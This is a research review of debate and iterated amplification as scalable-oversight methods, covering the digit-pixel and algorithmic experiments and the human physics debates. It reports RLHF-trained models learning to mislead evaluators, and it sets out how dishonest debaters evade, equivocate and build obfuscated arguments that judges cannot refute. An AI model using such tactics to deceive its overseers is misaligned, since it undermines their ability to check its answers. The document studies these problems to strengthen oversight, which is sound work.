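# Debate and Iterated Amplification: Why Two 2018 Alignment Proposals Took Years to Test

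## The two proposals of 2018 and what it would take to test them

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposed training methods for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check alone. Researchers at OpenAI published debate in May 2018 and iterated amplification in October. In debate, two AIs argue against each other and a judge decides which won. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of the AI being trained. The AI then learns to imitate the resulting answers, and the process repeats with the improved AI. The original experiments were toy ones, using images of handwritten digits for debate and five small algorithmic puzzles for amplification. Most tests with capable language models came in 2023 or later.

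### Where human feedback runs out

An AI system learns from a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Designing a city's transit system fits neither case, because a person may badly misjudge which of two designs is better, and the real outcome takes about ten years to see.

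For language models, the training signal often comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model then trains to score highly. This process rewards the model for winning people's approval, which works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once people cannot, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is telling the truth.

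*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) shows the effect. Wen and colleagues trained language models on question answering and programming, once with an ordinary, imperfect reward and once with a perfect one given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every unit test. With the perfect reward, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or fell. With the ordinary reward, approval rose much more, but evaluators also accepted wrong work more often, because the models had learned to persuade them.

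*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described tasks that are progressively harder for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. There are others they cannot perform but can judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so one might train a system to point out flaws as well as to give answers. But an alleged flaw can itself be mistaken in a way the person does not see, and that mistake must be pointed out too. Repeating this process leads to a debate between two systems, which continues until a person can tell which is right.

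### The debate game

The rules are short:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss, and each AI trains to raise its own chance of winning.

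The judge is a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, and follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to favour whichever AI said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One AI, Alice, answers Alaska, and the judge cannot tell from that answer alone whether somewhere better exists. The other AI, Bob, takes the lead by answering Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice regains the lead by replying that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, but Bob then points out that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels confident, because the judge may be missing a relevant fact. A judge who had forgotten about the passport, for example, would have felt sure of Bali after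 Bob's first answer.

This debate leaves out nearly everything one could say about the two places. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues were betting that strong debaters would choose the path so well that its outcome would reflect the whole tree. They compared it to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good but can count the score when two champions finish a game. This approach leads to two odd rules. A debater who changes course loses, so if Alice had answered Bali with "no, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. And a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's claims to win, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges might find this unnatural.

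"AI Safety via Debate" rests on what it calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a false answer is a poor choice, because an equally skilled opponent will find the flaw and show it to the judge. The paper also expresses the hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone. It further hopes that ordinary training methods would find that equilibrium, and that the resulting AIs would be about as capable as AIs without such training. In support, it gives a theorem that ideal play before an error-free judge can settle questions far harder than the judge could check alone, but it offers the theorem as an analogy and leaves the central claim to experiment.

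"AI Safety via Debate" also gives reasons debate might fail. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge may keep a false belief that one debater supports. The true argument may depend on concepts the judge does not have. Training could also cycle. Both AIs could learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because neither is lying, and then one could start lying and win for a while.

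Debate is a way to produce a training signal. Users of the finished system do not need to see a debate, because after training the AI can give just its opening answer. People also do not have to judge every training debate, since a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most of them.

### One cycle of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues write X for the AI under training and H for the human expert. When asked which of two transit designs is better, H first asks a smaller question, such as which design costs more in total, and a copy of X answers. H reads the answer and asks another question, perhaps which design serves its users better, or what could go wrong with each. After a fixed number of questions, H weighs the replies and writes a final answer. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system, written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X).

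Because H's time is expensive, a second model studies the records of these sessions and learns to do H's part, choosing subquestions and combining the replies. It then works through many more questions with copies of X. X trains on the results, learning to produce the final answer directly from the question, without the intermediate steps. That leaves X a little better than before, and in the next cycle the copies are better helpers. (In practice the stages run side by side.)

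At first, X answers at random, so H can settle only the questions that are easy enough to answer alone. X learns to answer those. H can then rely on X for the easy pieces of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer these too. As this repeats, H gradually changes from an expert into a coordinator. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. X need not think the way the team would, because splitting questions up, known as decomposition or factored cognition, serves only to generate training data.

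Through decomposition, the model X is supposed to learn the human H's values as well as facts. No outside measure defines a good transit system, for example, so H has to decide how much disruption a lower price is worth.

The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues need only a weak version of it, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and there are no office politics between them. As support, they cited human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They did not measure whether the assumption holds, and their experiments could not have done so because a hand-written algorithm took the place of H. They said the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

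In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a post for general readers, Christiano and Amodei split the assumption in two. A person must be able to identify the smaller parts of a task, and must be able to do the smallest ones. Defending a computer network, for example, breaks down into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how these might interact, and eventually into questions like whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Many tasks do not break down into such simple questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much a particular experiment matters to whether an AI is scheming (behaving well in training in order to gain power later). That is already a small piece of a larger assessment, but it still takes judgement, so decomposition helps there only if the piece is easier to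 judge than the whole.

### How the proposals relate

Irving and colleagues found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and both papers list Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei among their three authors. Both methods treat a hard question as a tree of easier ones and apply human judgement to small parts of it. In amplification, the human H chooses the part, and the copy of the model X that replies has no stake in the overall answer. In debate, an opponent chooses the part, looking for the weakest point, and an AI committed to defending its side replies. A debater learns by reinforcement from one verdict on the whole game, while X, in the simplest form of amplification, gets a worked answer to imitate for each question.

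The vacation question shows why the choice of branch matters. If a person can compare any two destinations, a two-move debate finds the best of any number of them, because an opponent will name a better place whenever one exists. With amplification, the person would have to run something like a knockout tournament, with more rounds as the list grows. More generally, amplification depends on a human questioner to think of the subquestion that exposes an error, while in debate an AI looks for it. This difference disappears if developers train the questioning model to expose inconsistencies in X's answers, and the result then looks much like debate.

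Experiments on one method provide some evidence about the other. Finding that people cannot split up real problems would hurt amplification more than debate, while finding that judges fall for skilled liars would hurt debate first.

### What a test needs

To test whether debate leads a judge to the truth, an experimenter must know the true answer (the ground truth) and hide it from the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, worked out what else a useful test requires. The false answer has to be plausible, or honesty could win just because the lie is obvious. The debaters have to know more than the judge. The debate should be too short to contain a full proof of the answer, or one side could write out the proof and the opponent would be unnecessary. The judge needs to be able to check some facts, because a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw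 would be useless. Finally, the debaters must be skilled, since among beginners honesty might win only because nobody had yet learned to lie well.

The hardest condition to meet in 2018 was that the debaters be more capable than the judge, since AI systems were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more information instead, such as a picture or story that the judge cannot see. This information asymmetry is easy to set up and control, but it may reward a debater merely for quoting the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the difference should ideally come from ability. In a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same mathematics problem or program, but the debaters are better at working with it.

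A test of debate also needs a baseline. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer with no opponent. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge can question the consultant but not trust it. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where one person faces one unreliable model. Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer by design. They therefore added open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, and a condition in which the judge answers without help.

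Most debate experiments assign sides in the same way, although the 2018 rules don't require anyone to lie. Irving and colleagues defended the practice, arguing that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an AI trained to play well would adopt it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used roles closer to the original game. A proposer offers its own solution, and a critic assesses it and is free to agree or disagree.

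When reading the evidence, it matters most whether an experiment runs a debate once or uses debate for training. In an inference-time experiment, researchers tell existing models to argue and then measure how often the judge is right. In debate training, the verdict becomes the reward, and over many games the debaters adapt to whatever wins. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, noted that prompting can only approximate debate, because the full method needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. Kenton and colleagues made a related point that the theory offers guarantees only for fully trained debaters. Training also risks judge hacking, in which debaters win the judge's approval without being more correct. An experiment that applies no pressure to win cannot show how far this would go. The same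 distinction applies to amplification. Experiments in which people split up a question among helpers test decomposition, but not the further step of repeatedly training a model on the results.

### The tests on the 2018 list

Irving and colleagues closed their paper with five areas of work that they thought debate needed.

1. Richer theory. Their theorem assumed judges who make no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. They wanted models with more realistic players.
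2. Human tests of value judgements. They asked whether debate brings out good answers on moral questions when the judge is biased, suggested fairness as a subject, and thought that researchers could start without waiting for AIs able to hold a general conversation. Experimenters have since put judges with prior beliefs in front of debates, for instance in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), but the questions there concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries.
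3. Machine tests with simple stand-ins. Nothing guarantees that self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against itself, succeeds in every game. They wanted games without the complications of language that still mimic some property of a human judge, as their digit experiment did with a judge who sees only a few pixels.
4. Debate in natural language, before real people, as soon as possible. If open conversation proved too hard, a narrower kind of dialogue might do.
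5. Interaction with other safety methods. Debate does not protect a system against inputs designed to fool it, or against conditions unlike those of its training, and the training itself could be unsafe even if its end point is good.

Christiano and colleagues left a shorter list for amplification, consisting of simplifications for later work to remove. A person should replace the algorithm, and the tasks should have no automatic score. X should perhaps learn a reward from the amplified system and train to maximise it, instead of imitating answers as it did in the experiments. Somebody would also have to assemble training questions broad enough to include every subquestion that might come up.

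### Three explanations for the delay

In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) asked Irving, by then at DeepMind, what had become of debate. Irving replied that he was still building up to it. He had not implemented the full system, and many of the major uncertainties were as large as before. That year, Bowman and colleagues saw many promising proposals but relatively little empirical work in scalable oversight as a whole. Researchers could have been slow for any of three reasons, each of which would leave different evidence.

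Perhaps testing took years because too few people worked on it. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that experiments didn't have to wait for better AI, since people can play the debaters as well as the judge, and Ought, a research organisation, was already using teams of people to mimic amplification. If effort was the bottleneck, such experiments should be few and small, even though they were possible from the start, and progress should follow staff and money, whatever the state of the models. Known problems should also go unexamined because no experiment was big enough to detect them. In forum comments, Irving has described one such case, the obfuscated argument. This is a large argument containing a flaw that neither debater can locate, and he thinks later experiments were too underpowered to detect it. Experiments can also be underpowered for other reasons, including that nobody knows how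 to build stronger ones.

Another possibility is that the models were not good enough. In the 2018 post that introduced debate, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate*, Amodei and Irving called the language models of the day insufficient for the test, so they used images instead. If this explanation is right, experiments with people should have gone ahead promptly while experiments with models waited. Early attempts with language models should have failed because the models argued badly, and debate under the same rules should have helped more with each stronger generation. A cluster of experiments should have followed soon after models learned to sustain an argument.

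The remaining explanation is that the ideas themselves had unsolved problems. If so, better models and more money would not have been enough. Results would depend heavily on details of the set-up, such as who picks the answers or whether the judge can see the source text. Researchers would keep rewriting the rules, and some failures would get worse as the debaters became more skilled. Irving told Filan in 2022 that the original game was wrong to keep the human judge silent until the end, because people obviously need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. As late as November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues observed in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists had mostly analysed debates before a judge whose behaviour the debaters already know, and had largely ignored how a model would learn from the verdicts.

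More than one of the explanations can be true, and a single result can fit several of them. If debate between weak models fails to help a judge, the models may have argued poorly or the rules may not reward the truth. Running the same debate with stronger models helps to separate these two causes. Experiments with human debaters never depended on the models. If few people ran them, too little effort went into testing the ideas, and if people ran them well but still hit problems they could not fix, the ideas themselves were flawed.

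## The first machine experiments: digit images and five algorithmic tasks

Researchers tested both 2018 proposals on small problems with known answers, so they could check whether each method found the right ones. In the debate experiment, two players could see a picture hidden from the judge. In the amplification experiments, a short program took the place of the human expert.

### A debate made of pixels

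MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Software can easily recognise a digit when it sees the whole image, so Irving and colleagues used a judge, a small neural network, that saw only six pixels, or four in a harder version. The debaters' extra information took the place of superior ability, and each pixel they revealed represented one statement in a debate.

The researchers trained the judge beforehand on random selections of nonzero pixels, which are the pixels in the pen stroke. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four, compared with about 10% for guessing. They then froze the judge, because training it during the debates would have required the true labels, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has those.

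Two players then saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing nonzero pixels until the judge had six or four of them. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won, even if the judge scored a third digit higher than both.

Irving and colleagues described an image of a 5 that Alice claims is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. Bob argues for 5 and reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge picks 5. The researchers reasoned that an image probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie.

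### Search instead of training

Nobody trained the players. A standard technique called Monte Carlo tree search chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 possible continuations of the game and running the frozen judge on the final position of each. The search concentrates on moves that have worked well, but it also gives a bonus to moves it has neglected:

$$U(s,a) = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

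*s* is the current position, *a* is a possible next pixel, and *N*(*s*,*a*) is how many times the search has tried that pixel. The constant *c* is 1. Irving and colleagues took the rule from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, where *P* comes from a trained network that suggests good moves. They had no such network, so they set *P* to one divided by the number of nonzero pixels, which treats every pixel alike. After the search, the player made the move the search had tried most often.

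The players could therefore check how the judge would react to any set of pixels before revealing one. Irving and colleagues described their set-up as the limit in which debaters make no errors on new cases. Real debaters would have to learn from past debates what persuades a judge, and might learn it badly. So the experiment measures what happens under strong play but does not test whether training would produce it.

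### Why the liar has to commit

Irving and colleagues ran the game under two rules. Under the looser rule, the liar never names a digit and wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten is wrong. The honest player has to guard against all nine wrong digits, because a liar who has been hinting at an 8 can switch to a 3 if the honest player's pixels rule out the 8.

Under the stricter rule, called precommitment, the liar names a false digit before the first pixel is revealed and must keep to it. To give the liar the best choice of lie, the researchers played nine games on each image, one for every false digit, and counted a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. Because the search is partly random, playing nine games also gave the liar more chances to win by luck. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's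 win rate was a little lower, at 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to switch | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The best-known result, the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, combines two effects. The judge must pick the right digit out of ten both when the pixels are random and when opposing players choose them and the liar is free to switch. So the difference in accuracy between these cases is the gain from having opposing players choose the pixels, which was 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Precommitment added another 14.5 and 25.5 points, respectively. It makes the judge's task easier, because only two digits are in contention and the honest player can choose different pixels to refute each lie.

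In the pixel experiments, precommitment is the equivalent of the rule that a debater who changes course loses. Irving and colleagues explained the second gain by saying that a short debate has less to cover when the argument is declared in advance.

The order of play mattered too. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first, barely better than the judge did on random pixels. With commitment, the gap shrank to about three percentage points. The second player has an advantage because it can copy any winning strategy of the first player by ignoring its opponent's latest move. In a real debate nobody knows which side is honest, so the organisers cannot give the honest side the last word. Irving and colleagues suggested having both sides speak at once, or playing each debate twice with the order reversed.

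Even after committing, the liar won on 11.1% of images in the six-pixel game. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had followed no obvious pattern, but successful lies clustered on two digits, with 5s particularly easy to pass off as 8s and 4s as 9s. Irving and colleagues thought this might be because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The easiest way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, and the rules did not allow that. If they were right, some of the remaining errors came from this restriction, which more skilful play could not remove.

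### What the digit game left out

The experiment compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels. It had no consultancy condition, in which one player picks all the pixels, so the results don't show how much the opponent contributed. The judge was also trained on random pixels but then had to classify images from pixels that players had chosen in order to win. A person who knew this might have discounted the evidence, but the judge's weights were frozen, so it could not adjust.

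The game also left out what makes debate risky: every pixel was true, whereas a debater using words can make false claims, and a network that scores pixels has no prior beliefs or emotions for a skilled speaker to exploit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described the results as promising but asked whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception. The digit game couldn't answer either question. Follow-up work stayed with images at first. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík showed how to use debate to train an image classifier.

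OpenAI staff also tried a debate game between people, using words, but only informally. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see it. They could say anything and draw rectangles to show where features were, but each could reveal only one pixel. In one example, the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass, and the honest player points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Irving and colleagues said the honest player tended to win, but they published no counts. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

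### Four processes running at once

In iterated amplification, the model X learns from a system that contains copies of X, so its target changes whenever X does. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether training could still be stable and efficient. They ran the stages of the cycle as four parallel processes:

1. The expert H answers questions with X's help, and a program stores every subquestion, reply and final answer.
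2. The model that stands in for H, written H′, learns from these records to predict each of H's decisions.
3. H′ works through many more questions with X, and the program stores only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs.

The processes have to overlap because they depend on one another. As X improves, H receives different replies and makes different decisions, so H′ needs new examples. For stability, the third process used an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

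Each question came with a body of facts, such as a list of links in a network. X read all the facts, but H saw only what it asked for. Some of H's questions were "primitive" requests for a single fact, which the program answered without involving X. These answers were guaranteed to be true, like the pixels in the debate game.

### Working out a fifth power

One of the tasks used permutations. A permutation, written σ, sends each number in a set to another number in the set, with no two going to the same place. The task is to find where a number ends up after several applications of σ. For example, suppose that σ moves eight numbers around a loop:

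1 → 4 → 6 → 3 → 8 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 1

The fifth power, σ⁵(1), is where 1 ends up after five steps. Following the arrows gives 4, 6, 3, 8 and then 2. H instead uses two rules that break a long jump into shorter ones:

- σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 5 is 2 × 2 + 1, H uses the rule for odd powers, with k equal to 2:

1. H asks X for σ²(1), and X answers 6.
2. H asks X for σ²(6), and X answers 8.
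3. H asks the primitive question σ(8), and the program answers 2.
4. H gives 2 as the final answer, and "σ⁵(1) = 2" becomes a training example for X.

This works only if X already knows how to find squares. X can learn squares and cubes from H alone, because H needs only primitive questions to work them out. Once X knows those, H can use its answers to work out the fourth to seventh powers, then the eighth to fifteenth, and so on up to the sixty-third. If X had wrongly answered 3 in the first step, the next two steps would have given 2 and 7, and X would have trained on a wrong answer. Mistakes at one level therefore carry over to the next, and Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

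Splitting up the problem saves work only because X learns to answer each kind of subquestion directly. If H had to find both squares with primitive questions, it would need five lookups, the same as following the arrows. To learn the subquestions, X needs practice on the small powers as well as the large ones. If the exponents had been drawn evenly from 2 to 63, only two in 62 would have been squares or cubes, so the researchers made each level equally common.

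### The five tasks and the results

All five tasks have known algorithms, which OpenAI described as solutions "we pretend we don't know". H knew only how to split each question.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after k applications of σ? | Make two jumps of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
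| Sequential assignments | Given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z), what is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
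| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask again from there | 20,000 |

In the shortest-path task, H cannot recognise the best first point on a route. H gets one suggestion from X, then either asks X for another or picks one of the starting point's neighbours at random. If both candidates are neighbours of the starting point, H asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. X's answers are nearly useless at first, but the random choices sometimes lead to a better route, and X learns from those improvements.

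Christiano and colleagues compared this with supervised learning, in which the model trains directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification called H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, at least hundreds of times fewer. X still needed a huge amount of training data, but H′ and the copies of X produced it.

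The reduction in examples is so large partly because the rules for splitting these questions are short and exact. For the permutation task, H′ had to learn little more than two equations, whereas nobody has written down how a planner breaks up a decision about a transit system. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and thought that imitating H might require a high-quality language model. They still expected learning to split a task to be usually much easier than learning to do it.

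The experiments' most limiting simplification was using a program in place of the human, H. Christiano and colleagues wrote that even if people can split up real tasks, the experiments did not show whether "it would be feasible to learn messy real world decompositions". OpenAI said that using a real person would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later.

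## Debates between people, 2019 to 2023

Before language models could argue well, the only way to test debate in words was to have people play the AIs. OpenAI had tried this informally with its cat-and-dog game. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began a longer test in which people who understood physics debated before judges who did not. A group at New York University then ran controlled studies using long stories, which it published in 2022 and 2023.

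Debate suits human players better than amplification does. Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI trials, told Filan (2021) that acting out a tree of 30 subquestions takes 30 people, because no one is allowed to see the whole problem. A debate takes two debaters and a judge.

### Physics questions at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained their aim by comparing the AI to a hired physicist. Someone who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. If a set of rules made the physicist answer well anyway, developers could use similar rules to train an AI that knows more than its supervisors. If no rules worked on people, training such an AI would probably be difficult too.

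The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but a careful grasp of concepts. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air pocket inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotes, but they preferred physics because the judge had to cope with unfamiliar concepts, which tested a capability gap.

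Good questions were hard to find. The team had trouble with one about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos settled the answer, but no one on the team could explain it, so a debater could report what happens but had no argument for it. Other questions turned out to be so vague that the "wrong" answer was defensible.

One debater argued honestly for the correct answer and the other for a clearly worse one. At first they took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to have workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judge the transcripts in large numbers. It would then compare their verdicts with two baselines: the judge's answer before seeing anything, and after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. The second resembles consultancy without the conversation.

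The team soon dropped the crowd workers, who tried to finish as fast as possible even after screening. They also suspected that judges needed to be able to question the debaters. But even smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question did not reliably reach the right answer.

The team replaced statistical comparisons with a target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. The target was quicker to check, so the team could revise the rules faster. It was also stricter, since a debate can beat a weak baseline even if the dishonest side wins a quarter of the time.

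### Evasion, recursion and cross-examination

In theory, an honest debater wins by steering the debate to the flaw in the opponent's argument. In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters often avoided this by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or asking new ones. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "varying" meant, then asked a question of their own. The judge could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

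The debater who framed the problem also had an advantage. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framing, so the honest debater had to attack a case that sounded sensible.

The team responded with a structured debate that goes deeper into one disagreement at a time, which they called recursion:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims. The argument, including the point it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
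2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

The team had not decided who should choose the objection in step 4, so they let the dishonest debater choose it to avoid overstating the strength of honesty.

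In a debate about how many primes there are up to 20, for example, the dishonest debater says nine and the honest debater says eight. In the next round they disagree about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and then about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or one. The judge then only has to check the numbers between 5 and 10, instead of every number up to 20.

But the liar can exploit the ambiguity of "between 5 and 10", which may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If it doesn't, the parts no longer add up to five. The liar can include 5 when challenged on the two primes and leave it out when challenged on the addition.

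The same trick recurred in the physics debates, where it was harder to spot. One dishonest debater argued that a floating iceberg sits deeper once its air has escaped, so "its displacement increases" and the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water doesn't rise, because the air was displacing water too. The displacement of the ice and air together does not increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning of "iceberg" suited the part of the argument under attack. With 250 characters and a judge who was new to the subject, the honest debater could not reliably explain the switch.

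Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were too many. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to cross-examination instead. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which knows nothing of what has happened since, and quote its answer to the judge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the saved copy whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the part that this meaning makes false. If it answers at random, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge a contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it uses little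 of the judge's ten minutes.

The researchers could not save a copy of a human debater, so they used substitutes. If a debater gave an answer that surprised the opponent, the two could return to the round it concerned, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. The researchers also designed a version with teams of two, in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the opponent's question, but they had not tried it when they first described it.

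By December 2020 the team had changed the rules again. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a liar who kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended. Debaters now had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can regain those points on reaching it, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing them.

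Uncertain claims needed a new scoring system. Suppose a statement is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99%. A judge who picks the forecast closer to the outcome will prefer the liar 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by how much the outcome favoured one forecast over the other. If the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome, the liar gains about 0.02 points when the statement is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, and so loses on average.

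The researchers also went back to using crowd workers as judges, but this time they screened them with a test. Candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

One problem remained after all these changes. The team first noticed it in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

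The debate rules assumed that the honest debater could find the flaw in a bad argument, so the judge was supposed to accept any argument in which the other side could not show a flaw. Obfuscated arguments violate this assumption because neither debater can locate the few wrong steps, even though both know the conclusion is false.

They showed with formal logic how to build such an argument. Suppose that the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about 50% likely, and then says:

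- **Step 1:** A is true.
- **Step 2:** If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong. It is step 1 if A is false and step 2 if A is true. (In formal logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) The honest debater knows that one step is wrong but can't tell which without working out whether A is true.

The liar can defend each step in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

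- **Step 1.1:** If B is true, then A is true.
- **Step 1.2:** If step 1.1 holds, then A is true.
- **Step 2.1:** If C is true, then step 2 holds.
- **Step 2.2:** If step 2.1 holds, then step 2 holds.

Only one of the four is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| The facts | The false step |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false, B is false | 1.2 |
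| A is true, C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true, C is false | 2.2 |

Each further round of splitting doubles the number of steps but leaves only one of them false. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ steps, and an honest debater who has to guess at every split reaches the false one with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in four after two rounds and one in 1,024 after ten. Otherwise the debate ends on a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

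In a physics debate, the liar would pick a relevant claim that sounded like what an honest debater would say and that would have about a 50% chance of being true if the liar's answer were wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

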